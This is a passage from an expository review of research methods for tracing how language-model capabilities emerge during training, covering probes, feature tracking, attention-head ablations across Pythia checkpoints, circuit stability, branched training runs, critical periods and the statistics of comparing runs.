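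Billa also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. Just before the models reached 50% accuracy, the probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. Part of this gap arises because the probes were scored on single characters and the models on whole answers. In the smallest model, the probe for addition was 75% accurate. If errors were independent, that would give about 42% on three-digit answers, and the model scored 43%. But the scoring difference can't explain the results for copying five digits in the 85-million-parameter model. Its probe was 96% accurate, equivalent to about 82% on whole answers, while the model scored 26%. Information about the answer was present before the model could use it, although a trained probe may compute part of the answer itself.

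### Following features through training

A single attention head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers instead track features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognizable patterns, such as plural nouns. Features are hard to follow across checkpoints because their directions change as the weights do. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) addressed this with a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features for many checkpoints at once. Each feature is active on the same text at every checkpoint but has a separate direction for each. The length of the direction vector at a given checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

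The researchers used 32 checkpoints each from Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed from the start and gradually faded, but most began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding word arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Among 100 features that another language model had rated for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

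Ge and colleagues connected features to performance by estimating how much each one contributed to a task and then removing the top contributors. One task was choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few dozen of the crosscoder's 98,304 features disrupted performance on this and two other simple tasks, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it. This is much stronger evidence of this connection than matching growth curves, though it concerns one middle layer of a small model.

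Features that recognize plural nouns appeared before features that recognize phrases like "near the desk". Three of the phrase features each contributed the most to the score at different points in training, so the model kept changing how it did the task after learning it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a related change in Pythia, where features that had detected specific word fragments came to detect abstract groups of words, even after accuracy had levelled off.

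### Disabling attention heads at each checkpoint

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. Their method, ablation at successive checkpoints, has five steps:

1. Measure the skill. The researchers used 504 pairs of sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured how far apart the model's representations of "lamb" were, and how much of the variance in people's ratings of the words' relatedness those distances explained ($R^2$).
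2. Find candidate heads, which direct attention from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, here "marinated" or "friendly".
3. Disable them by setting the weights that steer their attention to zero, or by resetting those weights to their values at step 1.
4. Disable control heads from the same layer that don't have this pattern of attention.
5. Compare the two losses in $R^2$ at the same checkpoint, and repeat at the others.

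In Pythia-14M, $R^2$ had nearly reached its final value of 0.15 by step 2,000. Two heads in layer 3 began attending to the deciding word at about the same time. Across the analysis, changes in a head's attention explained up to 77% of the variance in $R^2$ over training. But this match is weak evidence, because the logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85% of the variance in Pythia-14M.

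The ablations are more informative. The table shows how much further $R^2$ fell, on average over training, when the researchers disabled candidate heads than when they disabled control heads.

| Model | Change to the heads' weights | Extra loss of $R^2$ | Extra loss, as a share of the intact model's $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M, best layer | Set to zero | 0.03 | 21 points |
| Pythia-14M, best layer | Reset to step 1 | 0.05 | 33 points |
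| Pythia-410M, average of layers | Set to zero | 0.001 | 0.7 points |
| Pythia-410M, average of layers | Reset to step 1 | 0.001 | 0.4 points |

In the small model, the two heads clearly contribute to the skill but don't account for all of it. Disabling them made no difference until about step 1,000, when the skill first appeared. Trott notes that this is expected. The early result is weak evidence about the heads, though, because a score near zero can't fall much whichever part the researcher disables.

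Disabling one of the two heads did the most damage earlier in training, while disabling the other did the most damage later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". A study of only the final checkpoint would have underestimated the first head's importance.

The heads may also do something simpler than tell meanings apart. When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads mostly attended to "of", so it seems to attend to the preceding word. The other still attended to "friendly", but neither head reliably served the same function when a verb settled the meaning.

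In Pythia-410M, the effects were about 30 times smaller, and by the end of training they had vanished in the best-performing layer. This model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as Pythia-14M, and several may do overlapping work, so others could compensate when one is missing. The heads could therefore still be involved despite the weak result.

Rivière and Trott repeated the measurements, though not the ablations, on nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. The skill developed at similar checkpoints in all of them. But the head that attended most to the deciding word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. The relevant heads can therefore be in different layers even in runs with almost the same learning curve, so a researcher has to find them again in each run.

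### Supplying a part or keeping only a few

Ablation tests whether a model needs a part for a capability. Researchers can also test whether the part is enough to produce the capability by adding it to a checkpoint from before the model developed it. Baherwani and colleagues did this with pairs of neighbouring Pythia checkpoints from just before and just after a capability appeared. They recorded each attention head's attention pattern in the later checkpoint and imposed it on the same head in the earlier one. Changing up to 16 heads this way recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. Changing more heads gave a larger gain, so the capability depended on several of them.

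The rest of the earlier checkpoint must have been nearly able to do the task, since it needed only to attend to the right tokens. But the researchers chose the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the right answer to the prompt, so some gain was guaranteed. For a task like copying, directing a model's attention to the right tokens also supplies much of the answer.

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a model's internal activity is enough to preserve its predictions. They used eight checkpoints from each of seven models: three Pythia models, OLMo-1B, and three models that fill in missing words. At six feed-forward blocks per model, they split the activity into hundreds of components and searched for a small set to keep. They then put the reduced activity back into the model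 and tested it on new text.

When the aim was to preserve the model's predictions, the median share of components kept was only 6.6%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Preserving the block's activity took 73%. The 6.6% reproduced that activity hardly better than replacing it with its average would have, so the network may simply be able to work without most of what any one block does. Still, the kept components were several times more important to the model's error than a random set of the same size, so the selection wasn't arbitrary.

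In the Pythia models, OLMo-1B and one of the others, reducing the activity disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints. In EuroBERT-210M it disturbed them less, and in EuroBERT-610M there was no clear trend. The models differ in data, design and training objective, with one run each, so the study can't show why the trends differ. Bernas and colleagues did not estimate the first checkpoint at which a concept becomes sufficient, despite the question in their title. Their "concepts" are components of activity, which need not match any idea a person would recognize.

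### Whether the same parts keep doing the job

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), found that the parts can change while the method stays the same. The researchers traced circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model, through Pythia's training. To check a circuit, they replaced the activity everywhere else in the model with activity from a misleading prompt and required the circuit to keep at least 80% of the model's performance.

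One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, some attention heads find the repeated name, others use that information to direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name. One of the copying heads began copying after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Performance on the task did not drop, and the links between the three groups stayed important from when the circuit formed until the end of training.

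Heads also swapped roles in a task about the order of numbers. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may repair themselves when a part changes, but left the study of the mechanism to later work. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, though some changed substantially even late in training.

These were simple tasks in one family of models, and harder tasks may allow more than one method. Still, the results suggest that a skill's mechanism can persist through training even when no single head keeps its role in it. A researcher who disables the same head at every checkpoint could therefore conclude that the mechanism has disappeared when other heads have taken over that head's role.

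### Testing whether two capabilities share a mechanism

If changes in two skills, A and B, still correlate within a run after the researcher removes the trend, the model may use one part for both, or the same stretch of training text may have improved two separate parts. Disabling parts can help distinguish these explanations. The researcher should use checkpoints where the model has both skills, include an unrelated third skill, C, as a check, and measure each drop in performance relative to the drop from disabling control parts.

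| Skills that get worse | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A and B | A shared mechanism |
| A, B and C | General damage, or a part used for almost everything |
| Only A | A part specific to A, or B has a backup |
| None | The part isn't needed, or all three skills have backups |

Rivière and Trott's study offers a case for testing whether two skills share a mechanism. In addition to testing whether Pythia-14M could tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, they measured how strongly it prefers "wooden beam" to "beam wooden". Across seeds, this preference changed at about the same steps as the ability to tell meanings apart, and predicted that ability better than the training step did. However, they tested their ablations only on the meanings of ambiguous words. If disabling the two heads in layer 3 also weakened the preference for "wooden beam", that would be much stronger evidence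 of a shared mechanism than the matching curves are. The finding would still apply only to that run, because another seed might use separate heads for the two skills.

A serious difficulty with disabling parts of a model is that the damage can spread to other parts. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found five attention heads in GPT-2 that mattered for copying. Disabling them one at a time lowered the typical probability of the right word by about a third on average, far more than disabling random heads did. But it also lowered the typical probability of the right answer to addition problems by about a quarter, although the model never got one right. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which everything later in the model depends on, so harm to these two tasks alone doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Disabling the heads hurt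 copying more than addition, a difference that was clearly beyond chance in a smaller model but not in GPT-2.

Good controls can largely deal with this problem. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), disabling four heads together in the first layer of a trained model cut accuracy on a test task from 84% to 15%, while disabling four other heads in the same layer left it at 85%. Both ablations raised the model's general prediction error by a similar amount, so overall damage can't explain the difference.

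The same experiment illustrates redundancy. Disabling the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by between 1 and 25 points. Those losses add up to about 37 points, but disabling all four together lowered accuracy by 69. Testing only single heads would have missed almost half of the effect. Redundancy can also hide a mechanism that two skills share if only one of them has a backup. Disabling groups of heads addresses these problems, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. Pythia-410M has 73,536 pairs of heads, so researchers need other evidence, such as attention patterns, to choose which to test.

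Even if two skills depend on some of the same heads, those heads may not be what matters for both. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of heads whose removal would produce a chosen language impairment, such as aphasia, on each of two tasks. The groups for the two tasks often shared more heads than expected by chance. Yet in all seven comparisons with shared heads, disabling only those heads did not produce the impairment on either task. Testing the shared parts directly on both skills is therefore better than comparing two lists of important parts.

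The way researchers score two skills can also make them look linked when they aren't. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), researchers disabled parts of a model one at a time and measured the effects on comprehension and production. They withdrew their overall measure of how closely the two were linked because a term common to both scores explained the apparent link. For example, if two unrelated effects vary equally, and researchers subtract from each a third quantity that varies just as much and is unrelated to either, the results will correlate at 0.5.

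The ablation itself can also be done wrong. Huang found that one natural way to program it removes a mixture of all the heads' contributions instead of the contribution of a single head. The top five heads under this method included none of the top five under the correct one. Even the correct method creates activity that never occurred in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends setting a head's output to zero as a deliberately aggressive test of whether a model depends on that head. Researchers who want to work out how a mechanism operates often prefer to substitute the head's average output, or its output on a different prompt. A result is more convincing if it holds under several kinds of ablation.

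Because heads can change roles during training, the researcher can identify the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, or track features instead. If the part that two skills share moves to another head and both skills come to depend on that head, the evidence for a shared mechanism becomes stronger. If only one skill comes to depend on it, the two skills probably now use separate mechanisms.

Even a perfect ablation only tests what an AI model uses at a given checkpoint. In the mutualism model, one ability helps another to grow. Once both have developed, the second may no longer depend on the first. Disabling the first would then do no harm, even though it had been essential for learning the second. Researchers have to change the training to test that kind of dependence.

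## Changing the training from a checkpoint onward

To test whether a model needs one ability to learn another, a researcher can make two copies of a checkpoint, change the training of one to suppress the first ability, and continue training the other as before. If the second ability fails to develop in the changed copy but develops normally in the other, it probably depends on the first in that run.

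### The effect of a change on a single run

The individual causal effect of a change is the score of the changed branch minus the score of the unchanged branch at the same step. For run $i$ at step $t$,

$$\tau_i(t) = Y_i^{\text{changed}}(t) - Y_i^{\text{unchanged}}(t)$$

If the changed branch scores 57% on a coding test at step 100,000 and the unchanged branch scores 62%, the effect of the change is −5 points. A child can't be taught both with and without a new method from the same starting point, so only one of the two scores exists. Researchers who study people therefore compare groups, which gives an average effect. An average of zero could mean that the method does nothing, or that half of the children gain five points from it and the other half lose five.

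A full copy of a training run includes the weights, running averages of recent adjustments, the position in the training text and the learning rate schedule. If a public checkpoint contains only the weights, the researcher has to restart the rest, and should do so in the same way for both branches. This keeps the comparison fair, although the "unchanged" branch no longer reproduces the original run exactly.

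Some noise remains even with a complete copy. Processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify tiny differences. Replacing some of the text may also shift the order of everything after it. To measure this noise, the researcher can repeat each branch several times from the same checkpoint, with a different order for the remaining text, and compare the averages. With $R$ branches of each kind and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between repeats, the standard error of the effect is

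$$\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$$

In the repeated runs by Madaan and colleagues, scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. If repeated branches varied as much, the average difference between paired branches would have a standard error of 1.1 points with one pair and 0.36 points with ten. Branches that share most of their training probably vary less, but measuring how much less requires repeating them.

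### Retraining a model and rewinding one

In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should study how training produces a behaviour, and learn to redirect it during training instead of correcting the finished model. They also separate two questions about training data that researchers often confuse. One is what would change if a developer reshuffled the data, left out some examples and trained again. The other is how those examples affected this particular model in its actual training run. The answers differ because text has more influence when a model sees it late in training.

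Suppose a model happens to read a set of chemistry texts in the last 2% of its training. The developer goes back to the checkpoint just before the texts and continues training without them, and the chemistry score ends up six points lower. A branch like this shows how much the texts helped this particular model. Measuring how much they help on average under the same training recipe takes new runs with reshuffled data. The texts would usually come earlier in those runs, and leaving them out might lower the score by only two points on average.

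Even for one run, the credit given to separate texts may not add up to their combined effect. If two texts teach the same fact, the model might perform just as well when either one is left out, but much worse when both are.

A new run with the same seed as the original, but with the training changed from the first step, is in effect a branch from step 0. A run with a different seed is a different individual, so comparing it with the original mixes the effect of the change with the difference between seeds. Most experiments on whether one capability depends on another have used new runs and compared averages over a few seeds.

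### Blocking an early structure

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested whether models need a certain internal structure to learn grammar. They trained BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Early in training, some attention heads begin to link grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds".

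This syntactic attention formed abruptly, at about the same point in three runs with different seeds. Soon afterwards, scores rose sharply on BLiMP, a test in which the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. To find out whether the structure made this improvement possible, the researchers changed the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda\sum\gamma$$

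$L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error in predicting hidden words, and each $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between two grammatically related words. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The researchers started new runs with the change in place from the first step, using three seeds for each setting. The table shows average results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned the models.

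| Syntactic attention | Error on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the penalty applied throughout training, the sharp rise in grammar scores did not occur. However, these models still made about 70% of the usual gain over chance, which is 0.5 on BLiMP. Syntactic attention therefore seems necessary for some of the grammar that BLiMP tests, and Chen and colleagues accept that models eventually find other ways to represent part of that grammar.

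The penalty may also have harmed the model more generally, because the words grammatically related to a given word are often the best clues for predicting it. The penalty raised the overall error and lowered the GLUE score almost as much as it lowered the BLiMP score. A useful control would be to penalize attention between words that are grammatically unrelated but equally informative.

Comparing ordinary runs would have missed the connection, because the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with the models' capabilities across seeds. Rewarding syntactic attention also did not improve grammar. Both results make sense if a model needs only a minimum amount of it and every ordinary run exceeds that minimum. The lack of a correlation across finished models is therefore weak evidence that one property doesn't depend on another.

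### Changing the data at the start

Researchers can also hold back a structure by changing the training data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) wanted to control the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks.

To choose which data to change, they estimated how the part each head plays in the model's error would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training. These responses form a matrix $\chi$. A small change $dh$ in how much the tokens count then changes the structure by

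$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

To produce a desired change in structure, the researcher solves the equation for the change in the data, $dh = \chi^{+}d\mu_{\text{target}}$. Here $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, which gives the smallest change that should work. For the induction heads, the method picked out tokens that complete a repeated sequence, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat".

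Wang and Murfet then trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models for each weighting. At a weight of zero, the tokens stayed in the text but the models were not trained to predict them, and induction heads hardly formed. At a weight of four, the heads formed sooner and were stronger, and a model often had three instead of the usual one or two.

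This is good evidence that the repeated sequences cause the heads to form. It doesn't show which capabilities depend on the heads, because the experiment measured only the heads. A follow-up could test whether a later skill is delayed in the models without them. But practice on repeated sequences might also teach that skill directly, so a delay alone would not prove that the skill depends on the heads. A penalty on attention, like the one in the grammar experiment, has different side effects. If both methods delayed the skill, dependence would be a much more likely explanation.

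A second experiment steered small transformers towards one of two methods for judging whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, because a model that only counts will accept them as correctly nested.

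The researchers trained 100 models on each of three datasets, using ten seeds and ten data orders. On the original data, average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.31, with most models counting and some checking the nesting. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets lowered average accuracy to 0.004, so all 100 models counted. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of each bracket raised accuracy to 0.50. The researchers had predicted an increase because they meant these strings to make counting a more complex solution for the model, but the strings instead made checking the nesting a simpler one.

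These results also illustrate the difference between average and individual effects. With the first addition, no model checked the nesting, so every run that would otherwise have done so must have switched. The second addition's effect on individual runs is ambiguous. Suppose that 31 of 100 models check the nesting on the original data and 50 do on the changed data. Perhaps 19 switched to checking and none switched away, or 50 switched to checking and the original 31 all switched away. Comparing models with the same seed and data order would distinguish these cases, as long as repeats with identical settings rarely differ in whether they check the nesting.

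### Different early training and the order of skills

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested whether early training changes the order in which skills appear. They trained four models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One started from random weights. The other three first trained on about 2.6 billion tokens of symbols: nested brackets for one, simple algorithms such as sorting for another, and logical derivations for the third. In a derivation, the model received premises and a goal and had to produce the next step of the proof. Before switching these three models to English, the researchers replaced the parts tied to the old vocabulary and kept the rest.

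The model first trained on logic reached an average of 80% on 17 simple tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the model with no early training. Its final average was 87.4%, compared with 80.3% after early training on brackets, 76.8% after early training on algorithms and 77.3% with no early training. Yet all three models with early training were within 1% of the one without it on a standard measure of error in predicting text.

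The 2.6 billion extra tokens are too few to explain a saving of 36 billion. But the benefit may not come from logic itself. The derivations were up to 2,048 tokens long, while the other symbolic sequences were at most 128, so practice with long passages could also have helped.

The table shows how well the emergence orders agreed.

| Early training of the two models | Tasks compared | Rank correlation |
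|---|---|---|
| None and brackets | 14 | 0.80 |
| None and algorithms | 10 | 0.77 |
| None and logic | 14 | 0.80 |
| Brackets and algorithms | 11 | 0.77 |
| Brackets and logic | 15 | 0.56 |
| Algorithms and logic | 13 | 0.90 |

The average of 0.77 is close to the 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found between ordinary models. The 0.77 may be more impressive, because each comparison behind it apparently includes only tasks that both models learned, so shared failures can't inflate it. Early training seems to have changed when skills appeared more than it changed their order.

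With so few tasks, the individual figures are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.56 over 15 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.85. All four are also new runs, each with one full-length seed. Cheng and colleagues trained extra seeds for only 10 billion tokens, to check the models' internal organization. It is therefore unclear whether early training on brackets and on logic leads to different orders, or whether two seeds with the same early training would differ as much.

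### Fine-tuning from successive checkpoints

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. When a researcher fine-tunes each checkpoint of a run in the same way, the resulting models are true branches of that run, and they can show progress that ordinary tests miss.

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro and Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on 6,000 examples per task. One task was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Before fine-tuning, with four examples in the prompt, the model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, up to about step 424,000. Every checkpoint had the same fine-tuning, so the difference must come from pretraining. An analyst with only the four-example scores would have concluded that pretraining did nothing for this skill and that the skill was unrelated to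 everything that improved.

On HellaSwag, by contrast, ordinary scores rose early in pretraining, and fine-tuning didn't help any checkpoint, even those that still scored poorly.

It isn't clear what the hidden progress on MNLI consists of. Later checkpoints may already know how to judge whether one sentence follows from another and only need to learn the answer format. Or they may know more English, which helps them learn the task faster from the same examples. Fine-tuning on less data would help distinguish these explanations, since a dozen examples might teach an answer format but could hardly teach a new skill.

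Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, varied the amount of data, though in order to forecast when capabilities would appear. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and plotted each score against the checkpoint's pretraining loss, $L$. Scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to some value $E$, then rose:

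$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

$B$ is the score before the rise and $A$ is the slope after it. Fine-tuning raised $E$, so weaker checkpoints could do the task, and more fine-tuning data raised it further. For example, suppose $E$ is 2.0 with ordinary prompts and 2.2 after fine-tuning, and the score rises by 100 points for each unit that the loss falls below $E$. A checkpoint with a loss of 2.1 would score at chance on the ordinary test but about 10 points above chance after fine-tuning.

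The researchers modelled how $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, and extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. On four benchmarks, this predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which the ordinary score would begin to rise. In some cases the prediction used only models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach that point.

Snell and colleagues also found that checkpoints from models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss had similar scores, both before and after fine-tuning. A half-trained large model thus scored about as well as a smaller model further along in training. The researchers concluded that, for their purposes, checkpoints from one run are as useful as finished models of different sizes. But the three models belong to one family, and two models can have the same average score while differing on particular skills.

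Fine-tuning a checkpoint on one skill and testing it on others is also a rough test of mutualism, which predicts that strengthening one ability will raise others. Sun and Dredze found something closer to the reverse, as checkpoints fine-tuned on classification did 61% worse on average at tasks such as writing summaries. Fine-tuning on one set of paraphrase questions even lowered scores on other such sets, though fine-tuning on MNLI raised scores on related tests.

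This is weak evidence against mutualism, because intensive practice on one narrow task also makes models forget other tasks. A fairer test would continue ordinary pretraining in both branches, give the changed branch slightly more practice in one skill, and measure whether its other skills then improve faster.

As is usual in branching research, Sun and Dredze estimated uncertainty only by resampling the test questions, because they said measuring the randomness of training itself would take a great deal of computation. A difference between two neighbouring checkpoints could therefore be due to chance, though a steady rise over many checkpoints is unlikely to be.

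### Whether the timing of a change matters

A critical period is a stage of development when an experience has effects it would not have later. If training runs have critical periods, the effect of a change to the training depends on which checkpoint the researcher branches from.

Chen and colleagues found something similar for syntactic attention. When they penalized it briefly, it formed faster and more strongly once the penalty ended. After a longer penalty it formed later and more weakly, and with a long enough penalty it no longer rose abruptly. The turning point was at about 6,000 steps, when the penalized models began to rely on another strategy. Models did worst when the penalty ended during that change. Two such runs with the same seed are identical until the penalty ends in one of them, so they amount to branches of a single penalized run.

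The best-known critical period in people concerns language. A second language becomes harder to learn after childhood. Adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language, but young children can lose theirs completely. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary learning is enough to produce these effects by training models on equal amounts of two languages, either mixed from the start or one after the other.

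Unlike people, the models learned the second language as well or better when it came later, and they forgot the first. The researchers then continued training from the same first-language checkpoints, with a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for the first language. With this penalty, the second language became harder to learn and the first harder to forget, as in people. A loss of flexibility is therefore enough to cause both effects, although this doesn't show that it causes them in people.

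Apparent forgetting may also be incomplete. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models kept traces of an early language after training on it stopped, even when they had no measurable skill in it, and that these traces could support later learning. Because the models' capacity to learn was fixed, the order of experience alone can have lasting effects. As with MNLI, an ordinary test could miss these effects.

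The learning rate can create a false critical period. Most training schedules lower it over time, so a branch from a late checkpoint changes the weights less than one from an early checkpoint, regardless of how the model itself has changed. According to *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained on faulty data early on almost caught up with normal ones when the researchers reset the learning rate. Studies that branch from several checkpoints should therefore try more than one learning rate at each.

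*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes an experiment that took this precaution. The researchers trained models on artificial data before, during or after ordinary pretraining, then fine-tuned them to answer questions. The artificial data helped most before pretraining and less during it. After pretraining, it brought no average improvement even at the best learning rate tested, so a low learning rate is unlikely to explain the missing benefit. Repeating the artificial data at 25%, 50% and 75% of pretraining had mixed effects, so the advantage may be specific to the start.

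The most sensitive period sometimes comes after the start of training. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which models memorized new text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training. They suggest that models very early in training have plenty of unused capacity but haven't yet learned enough about language to store a passage word for word.

Nobody yet has a general way to tell when such periods end. To prepare models for later data, *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) mixed small amounts of it in throughout the earlier training, because the length of the sensitive period was unknown. Smaller models needed more of this data than larger ones.

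The text just before the checkpoint can also matter. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes training models on eight languages in a repeating cycle while measuring how well they could still learn Vietnamese. The result depended heavily on which language had come last, with English the most helpful, so the researchers had to average over successive measurements to see any longer trend. A single branch could similarly be misleading about a whole stage of training if it happened to follow unusual text.

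### From one run to others

If the difference between two sets of branches is larger than repeats could produce by chance, the change altered that run, even if no other run would respond the same way. The difference doesn't show which part of the change was responsible. For example, penalizing attention may have side effects that produce the difference. If a skill doesn't appear in the changed branch, the researcher has shown only that it didn't appear within the steps observed.

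A single run can refute a claim about all runs, but it cannot establish such a claim. For example, the claim that grammar always needs syntactic attention would be false if grammar developed fully in even one branch where syntactic attention never formed.

To estimate the average effect for a recipe, the researcher has to branch from several runs with different seeds. Suppose that the true effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$. With $N$ runs and $R$ pairs of branches from each, the standard error of the average effect is

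$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2 + 2\sigma^2/R}{N}}$$

The table compares three ways of using ten pairs of branches, assuming the effect varies by 2 points between runs and repeated branches vary by 0.8.

| Design | Standard error for each run's own effect | Standard error for the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 10 pairs | 0.36 | 2.03 |
| 5 runs, 2 pairs each | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10 runs, 1 pair each | 1.13 | 0.73 |

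Ten pairs from one run give a precise estimate for that run but little information about others. Taking one pair from each of ten runs gives the best estimate of the average across runs, but it can't separate real differences between runs from noise. Two pairs per run are therefore a reasonable compromise.

PolyPythias already has enough runs to make such a study feasible for small models. A branch that covers only the last tenth of training takes a tenth of the computation of a full run, so ten pairs would take as much as two full runs. The researcher should also decide whether to branch at the same step or at the same loss, because at the same step a run that learns quickly may be past a sensitive stage that a slower one has not reached.

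The average would still apply only to that recipe. Researchers would need to branch from other runs to extend it to larger models or different training text, and the largest models often have only one run to branch from.
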